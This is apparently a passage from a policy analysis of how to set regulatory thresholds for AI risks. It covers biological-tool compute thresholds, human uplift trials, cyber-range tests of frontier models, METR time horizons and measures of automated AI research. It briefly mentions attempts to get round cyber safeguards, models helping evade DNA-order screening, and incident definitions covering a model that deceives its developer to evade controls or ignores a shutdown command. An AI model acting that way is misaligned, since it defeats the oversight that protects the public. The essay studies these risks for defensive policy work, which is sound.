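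The drafters may have expected many more models to reach the threshold than did. In its first survey, Epoch AI reported that the compute used for biological models was growing by a factor of 8 to 10 each year. At the lower rate, the compute used for the largest model would have grown from 6 × 10^23 operations in mid-2023 to about 2 × 10^25 by the time Evo 2 appeared, but Evo 2 used only a ninth of that. After expanding the data to more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov found that the rapid growth had mostly happened between 2017 and 2021 and had then slowed markedly.

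### The tools below the line

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for risky tools without using compute as a criterion. For their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, they collected more than 1,000 tools, sorted them by purpose (such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens) and closely assessed 57 of the most advanced. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index rates a tool by how useful its capabilities would be for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. The assessors put 13 of the 57 in the highest category of misuse potential. Eight of those were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

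The index understandably doesn't name the tools it covers, since a ranked list would also help people who want to misuse them. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the 13 used more than 10^23 operations, but it can't be many, because so few biological models of any kind have. RAND has since started a successor project, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

Epoch AI's 2026 survey covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. The known compute figures range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters would need 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, about eight times as many tokens as all known proteins would provide. Most developers would have no reason to train such a small model for so long.

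Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much either. Epoch AI thinks the quantity and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities relevant to misuse. It has also found that the leading specialised models, which predict particular properties of proteins, use about a tenth as much compute as the leading protein language models. A threshold low enough to cover the specialised models would also cover hundreds of harmless ones. About one in five of the 1,196 models is a fine-tuned version of an older model, most often one from Meta's ESM-2 family, which are all below 10^23.

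### How much general models help

For general models, developers rely on capability thresholds, and the evidence comes mainly from uplift trials. One such trial led Anthropic to apply its stricter biological safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or more.

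So Opus 4 was below the threshold, and every plan contained errors that would have made it fail, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out danger. That seems right, given how few people took part. If the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86. Anthropic also explained that its policy at the time required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well short of the threshold, which is a sensible place to put the burden of proof.

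OpenAI did much the same two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that its new agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the agent as having reached that threshold as a precaution. Trials with human participants were rare at this point. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

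Two larger studies of models from the same period point in opposite directions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. About 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

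In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal lab experience to work with or without language models, unguided, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks simulated the work of producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Participants with models got further through the individual steps, however, and pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold uplift, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

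So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The main result would have been statistically significant only if about 13 people with models had finished, a rate roughly two and a half times that of the other group.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan, up to two days | 2.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer, up to 13 hours | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
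| Hong and colleagues, whole sequence | 153 novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | The same 153 | Laboratory work, pooled estimate | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

If a regulator applied Anthropic's two thresholds to all of these, models from mid-2025 would fall in the uncertain range between them on the computer problems and well within the acceptable range in the laboratory. An uplift threshold therefore has to specify a task and a user.

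The laboratory result was reassuring at first because it suggested that beginners fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. A reanalysis in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakened that explanation by using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original coding counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore about 41%, not 21%, and many of the others had followed bad advice from a model. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*,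 likewise warn against treating inexperience as a security measure. It would be unwise to set a threshold today based on a trial that used models from the summer of 2025.

People with expertise are also part of the danger. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic gave a planning task to 33 biologists at PhD level. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those without scored 0.37, though no plan was fully workable. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with experienced biologists in a laboratory. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked trained scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development.

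Anthropic now has two thresholds that reflect this difference. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for these weapons but not the critical level above it, and that Google added precautions anyway.

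California's compute threshold may exclude models whose developer thinks they could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, has the CB-1 safeguards. If Vladimir Nesov's guess about Anthropic's recent disclosure is right, several of this year's Opus models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

CB-2 is harder to test than CB-1 because few people have the expertise that a model would have to replace. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the decision depended mostly on tests that take a lot of human labour, and that the newest automated test it knew of dated from May. OpenAI is trying other measures. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to predict which hypotheses the results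 would support. This test has the advantage that the model can't look up the answers, but 21 results are very few.

A capability threshold also hinders legitimate scientists, because the safeguards it triggers block some of their work. In August 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards raised too many false alarms and loosened them so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests, but it kept the blocks on virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company now offers the same model in two forms, Fable with strong safeguards for everybody and Mythos for organisations it has vetted. A regulator could likewise require developers to verify who gets the full version of a model that crosses a threshold, instead of withholding it from everyone.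 Setting the threshold too low would then do much less damage.

### Chemical weapons, folded in

Developers mostly treat chemical and biological weapons as one domain. OpenAI has a single "Biological and Chemical" category, but its system card for ChatGPT agent defines the High threshold by severe biological harm. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover both kinds of weapon, but its tests focus heavily on biology. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers chemical risks in part of one page and biological evaluations in about twelve. The uplift trials described above were all about biology.

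Developers can defend this on grounds of severity, because a pathogen, unlike a chemical, can spread from person to person. But chemical weapons can easily meet California's definition of a catastrophe. A model might also be good at chemistry and weak at virology, and a joint threshold based on biological tests would then miss the chemical risk.

Biden's biological threshold didn't cover chemistry, because models that design small molecules learn from chemical structures rather than biological sequences. The best-known demonstration of misuse involves such a model. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts how researchers took a drug-discovery AI system, reversed its aim to favour toxic molecules, and had 40,000 candidates within six hours. Designing a molecule is a long way from making and using it, and the article adds that quite a few scientists think existing controls are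 enough. Still, small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's survey, and no compute threshold has ever applied to it specifically. A separate chemical threshold, with its own scenario and tests, would add little to developers' burden and would show whether the biological results also hold for chemistry.

### What to use instead of compute

For biological design models, the type of training data is a more promising first filter than compute. Developers know what data they will use before training starts, so a rule based on data can apply as early as one based on compute. It would also track the risk more closely, if Epoch AI is right that data is what limits these models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes classifying pathogen data by how much each type could enable misuse, restricting a narrow part of it and keeping the rest freely accessible.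 It calls for experts to decide together which data to restrict, because each developer currently decides alone what to leave out.

Epoch AI's data gives a rough idea of how such a filter might work. The group could identify the training data of 1,009 of its 1,196 models, and 38 of those used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of the 38 were probably built to track outbreaks or design vaccines, and other databases hold pathogen data too. But a small team of experts could review a few dozen models, whereas a threshold of 10^23 would give them only a handful, possibly the wrong ones.

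Data rules have two weaknesses. Much of the relevant data is already public, and a government can't recall it. Epoch AI also warns that if a developer removes pathogen data from the training set but releases the model's weights, somebody can fine-tune the model on the missing data and recover the capability. Restrictions make the most sense for data that laboratories have yet to produce, which takes money and expertise to generate.

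Testing biological models for dangerous capabilities would be better still, but only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had risk-related evaluations, and 68% of the models that had them were frontier language models. Universities make most of the other models, and a university group rarely has the staff or the security to design such tests. Only 1.4% of the models that aren't frontier language models have any documented safeguards. Realistically, a government institute could test the few tools left after a data filter and a rating like RAND Europe's, and developers could restrict access to any that fail. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework for restricting access, in which a user's access depends on the tool's risk level and on checks of who the user is.

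Those tests should include an AI agent using the tool. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents built on language models can now do some design work with biological tools on their own, which opens the tools to people who couldn't have operated them and lets experts try far more designs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses the same combination in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Combining agents with these tools makes it harder to separate models that advise from models that design. It is also a problem for any compute rule, because a tool trained with 10^21 operations becomes more dangerous when a better agent comes out, even though the tool's training compute hasn't changed. The agents still have limits. In October, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026)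 reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found better answers to biology questions but continued difficulty with a complete design task.

Governments can also act at the point where a design has to become a physical thing. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and check who their customers are. This works whichever model the customer used, including one that no threshold covers, and it is the only one of these measures that would stop an attacker who used no AI. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get around screening. In results from May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, the models managed parts of the task but never all of it. Institutes should repeat the test with each new generation, because screening offers less protection once a model can help someone get around it.

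Screening doesn't show developers when a model needs safeguards, so it complements a capability threshold but can't replace one. It also does nothing about chemical weapons, and it is weakest against governments. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which others have to deter. A state can make its own DNA but may lack the few specialists needed for a new weapon, which is the shortage CB-2 concerns.

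## What thresholds suit cyberattack and automated AI research?

Hacking is easier to test than biological uplift, where a laboratory trial takes weeks and experts still have to guess how the result relates to a real attack. Evaluators can build a copy of a company's network, tell a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. Automated AI research is harder to test because the concern is the pace of the whole field, which no test of a single model can measure. Models improved quickly in both domains in 2026, and in both, a model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do.

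### Testing models on a simulated network

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles that each require one skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. But a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can manage each step separately may still fail to put them together. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

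One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours, AISI estimates. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, that version was also the first model to solve a range built around an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

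The network in The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended defensive practices and has no planted route, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

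| Model | Range | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released versions. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a similar company, but they probably don't explain why both Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

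GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore a bigger source of doubt than the small number of runs.

Cost also matters for a threshold because it affects who could mount an attack. The gang in the earlier example had $200,000, enough for more than a thousand attempts at $168 each if the gang could get the model without its safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

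### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. It also meets the threshold if, given a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second condition. The network was hardened, no human helped the models and they had no prepared route. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is good evidence that their strategies were new. The range is weaker evidence for the first condition, since one simulated network is not "many" real critical systems.

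Tests by the security company Irregular come closer to the first condition because they use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Better models can also still score higher on this test, unlike one where a model has already scored twelve out of twelve.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical capabilities, so it gave the model a Critical rating when it released it in September. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, finishing on 13 November. OpenAI released that model on 17 November, also with a Critical rating, and two weeks later AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

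This is the clearest case so far of a government test informing a developer's threshold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra exceeded it. A disagreement would test the arrangement more, because AISI cannot make a company accept its findings.

OpenAI also released both models after they crossed the Critical threshold, but with stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would still give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. Still, a regulator that relied on this threshold would need to test the safeguards as carefully as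 the model.

### A cyber threshold for every company

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., July 2026) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tries to write minimum thresholds that all three could adopt. OpenAI's High threshold, the level below Critical, and Google's single cyber threshold cover roughly the same harm. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. As a result, GPT-5.5 triggered safeguards under OpenAI's policy in April after finishing The Last Ones in two of ten runs, while Anthropic's policy set no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten in the later test.

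Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards as soon as it can finish The Last Ones at all. Testers would have to give every model the same software tools and a budget of 100 million tokens. Without a fixed budget, a tester could keep a model below the threshold by stopping early. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

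The proposal has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run cannot decide the matter. But they chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would be enough.

This makes the number of runs part of the threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the number in advance so that testers can't adjust it afterwards, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a model with a 5% success rate should count as crossing the threshold.

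They also estimate the harm a model would cause at different levels of access. For each kind of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then add up the results and subtract the damage that would happen without AI. They estimate that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

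These figures are too uncertain to set a threshold by. Most of the inputs are the researchers' guesses, and the total leaves out the benefit to defenders who use AI. That omission matters because about 73% of the estimated harm comes from common, low-skill crime, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. The calculation is more useful as a reminder that a model can be acceptable for a few vetted organisations to use but not for everybody.

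The Last Ones is a sensible first threshold, and a hardened range like Zero Energy could be a second, with stricter duties. Neither will be useful for comparing the best models for long. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The obvious next step is a range with people defending it, which would also be closer to what a real attacker faces.

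### How long a task can AI complete?

For AI research, the best-known measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

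In the standard method, METR gives models a set of tasks that people have already timed, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which it has a one-half chance of success), and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours, so a threshold has to specify the success rate it requires.

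In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers METR can check. At that rate, a threshold of 160 hours, about a month of human work, would be roughly nine months away.

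The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a model could then cross a fixed threshold about four months earlier or later than it seemed to.

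METR's tasks are also tidier than much of the work in an AI company. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of judgement to decide which experiments to run.

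Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such projections with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how models handle real research tasks. At 80% reliability, projections based on a capability index gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those projections extrapolate from METR's results, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But it is a good reason not to treat a one-month time horizon as proof that a model can replace a researcher for a month. A time horizon is probably best used as an early warning that prompts a closer look inside the company.

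### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

METR examined Anthropic in this way in October 2026, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

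Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a doubling of the earlier rate. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic would be about at that threshold, but at 1.3 times the earlier rate it would be well short.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

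Even the published graph of capability scores can be interpreted in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports that the scores fit quite well with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Training a larger model could produce such a jump without any help from automated AI research.

Naam's comparison comes from OpenAI's measurements of how long a research task its models can complete inside the company. Under OpenAI's formal threshold, a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it causes a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and the company can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for the Critical level in biology and cyberattack, but only for the lower High level in self-improvement. That makes sense because the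 Critical definition depends on the pace of several releases, so testing one model can't show whether it has met the definition.

### A threshold for the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues turned these company definitions into a formula. Let C be a model's score on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and let t be its release date. The newest leading model from a company is number n, and an earlier one, k releases before, is number n − k. The company's rate of progress is:

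r = (C_n − C_(n−k)) ÷ (t_n − t_(n−k))

The baseline rate, r₀, is the rate over a fixed period in the past. The company crosses the threshold if:

r ÷ r₀ ≥ 5, and t_n − t_(n−k) ≥ 3 months

If a company releases models every few weeks, evaluators go back to its most recent model that is at least three months old. The baseline has to stay fixed because a steady acceleration would otherwise raise it too, and the company might never cross the threshold.

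Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored 161 when Anthropic released it in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out 61 days before, so Anterola and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 instead, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before it. For the baseline, they used Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart.

- Recent rate: r = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year
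- Baseline rate: r₀ = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year
- Ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.7

Anthropic was therefore well below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

The number five comes from OpenAI's definition. To reconcile it with Anthropic's, Anterola and colleagues calculated how much extra progress each definition allows before a company reaches the threshold. Doubling the normal rate of progress for a year adds a year of normal progress, because (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months. Five times the normal rate for three months adds the same amount, because (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months.

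The formula doesn't preserve that equivalence. A company that progressed at twice the normal rate for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress but never cross a threshold of five. The formula is much more permissive than Anthropic's definition, although Anterola and colleagues present it as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted.

A better rule would use the extra progress itself. If T is the length of the period in months, a company would cross the threshold when:

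(r ÷ r₀ − 1) × T ≥ 12

Mythos Preview would still have been below the 12-month threshold in April, at about 1.66 × 4.4 ≈ 7.3 months. METR's later estimate of a doubling over about a year comes to 12 months, exactly at the threshold, with a range from 3.6 to 24. Under this version of the threshold, the question would have come up in October, when there was good reason to ask it.

Both versions assume that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like this. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same difference in temperature, a point on a benchmark can be a small improvement or a very large one. In the Mythos example, both gains were 16 points, so the ratio depends only on the number of days. If the second 16 points represented 1.9 times as much progress as the first, the ratio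 would be just over five and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold.

Time horizons have the same problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index with different benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A common threshold would need one index, run by someone outside the companies.

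The other large assumption is that AI caused the gain. More chips, more staff or a single good idea could also produce a burst of progress. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on benchmarks of AI research skill rose at the same time and whether the company's use of compute departed from its trend. They also argue that the cause may not matter, because faster progress from any cause leaves less time to prepare for new dangers. That is right if crossing the threshold triggers extra testing and reporting, but less convincing if it restricts how a company uses AI agents in research, since those agents might have had little to do with the gain.

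The formula also lags, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model existed, and the model can only speed up research afterwards. Measuring from release dates makes the lag worse. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back until 268 days after Opus 4.5, the measured rate would have halved even though the capability already existed. Evaluators should instead count from the day a company's own staff can use a model, which would require companies to report that date.

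### What a compute threshold could still do

Training compute is a poor trigger for regulating either cyberattack or automated AI research, partly because a model can do more when it has more compute to run on. Regulators could count the compute used to run models instead, but this would work much better for research than for cyberattack.

A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^19 operations in an attempt at The Last Ones with the full budget of 100 million tokens, which is a millionth of the EU's threshold for training. Any threshold for running compute low enough to cover one attack would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary use.

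Automated research is different because its effect depends on scale. Suppose a company ran 100,000 agents on AI research all year, each producing 50 tokens a second with a model of the same size:

10^5 × 50 × 10^11 = 5 × 10^17 operations per second

Over a year, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a little less than the estimate for training GPT-4. A company would almost certainly know it was doing this, and it can count the chips it has assigned to the work. A cluster just large enough to be reportable under President Biden's order could have run two million of these agents, even at a tenth of its full speed.

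The EU and California thresholds miss nearly all of this because they don't count inference compute. A regulator could require a report once a company uses more than, say, 10^25 operations a year to run agents on its own AI research. That threshold would go out of date as agents became more efficient, and companies might disagree about what counts as research. It would therefore be a weak basis for restricting anyone, but good enough for deciding which companies METR or an AI safety institute should examine.

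The same reports would help show whether automation caused a jump in a company's capabilities. Automation would be the likelier cause if the compute used by the company's agents rose sharply while its compute for training and experiments stayed on trend. If compute for training and experiments had tripled instead, that increase might explain the jump. Companies treat these figures as trade secrets, so they would probably share them with a regulator only in confidence.

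## What does each party know, and what keeps it from sharing it?

Regulators are missing many facts that would help them set thresholds, such as how much compute a company uses to run its AI agents. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, and security agencies know what capabilities real attackers lack. A threshold for a particular danger depends on both, but each side has reasons, some of them good, for not sharing what it knows.

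### Developers

The company that trained a model knows the most about it. It knows how much compute it used for training, how its unreleased models performed, and when something nearly went wrong. Companies treat most of this as a trade secret, which is why Sam McCandlish's remark in December about Claude's training compute was news.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US law published in June 2026, shows how much a company would hold back even under rules it had written itself. Developers could redact trade secrets from their public reports, along with anything that would endanger public safety or security. An outside evaluator would see the full version but couldn't disclose "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size". Size is one of the two inputs to the compute formula, and cost is a fair guide to how much compute was used, so the public couldn't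 verify whether a model was above the threshold. That is tolerable if the regulator has the real figure, but independent researchers still couldn't check whether the threshold is in the right place, because they would need compute figures and test results for many models.

Secrecy about dangerous capabilities is easier to defend, because a detailed account of which steps in making a pathogen a model gets right would help people who want to make one. Anthropic sensibly proposes that a reader of the redacted public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone who has seen everything. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic would probably fail that test.

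Under the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones that they use only internally. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 over six months, so a regulator relying on the last report could know only about models much less capable than those the company's own staff are using. Anthropic accepts that the reports may have to become more frequent.

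Near misses would mostly stay inside the company. Developers would have to tell the government about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition covers only four things: stolen or maliciously modified weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that ignored a shutdown command but did no harm wouldn't count unless it had also deceived its developer in that way. Such cases are probably far more common than disasters, so they may be the best evidence anyone will have of how a capability turns into harm.

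### Security agencies

Biological and cyber experts can discuss most of their subject in public, but in the United States, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law, even if a private person works it out independently. A developer therefore can't simply write its own test of whether its model gives dangerous nuclear advice, and its staff might not recognise a correct answer.

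The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, has helped Anthropic detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology without revealing weapons secrets. The agency began testing Claude in April 2024. It gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, and Anthropic used the list to generate hundreds of artificial conversations and build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful test conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. By then, the company had begun using it on real conversations with Claude.

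This approach suits thresholds well, because a tester needs to know what to look for but usually not why. An intelligence agency could tell an institute to test whether a model can help with a particular step, without revealing which group is stuck on that step. But outsiders can't check the agency's list of signs. The 95% figure measures how well the classifier matches those signs, so it would be just as high if the agency had overlooked a route to a weapon.

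Nuclear weapons are also an unusually easy case because one agency holds most of the secrets and few people have an innocent reason to want them. In biology, by contrast, much of the dangerous knowledge is already in journals, and thousands of scientists need it for their work. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret because they want to use it in their own cyberattacks, so they may be reluctant to help anyone build a test around it.

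### AI safety institutes

Institutes have the staff to test models but mostly depend on companies for access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, and to collaborate on research into risks and safeguards. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to delay a release. The UK institute also relies on companies' consent. The two institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024 and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

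AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough time for a cyber range but too short for an experiment like the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. An institute with access like this can check a cyber threshold before release, but for biology it has to rely on written tests and whatever human trials the developer has already run.

The company also decides which version the institute gets, whether to switch off the safeguards, and how much to say about training. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model. A legal right of access, like the European Commission's, would remove that worry.

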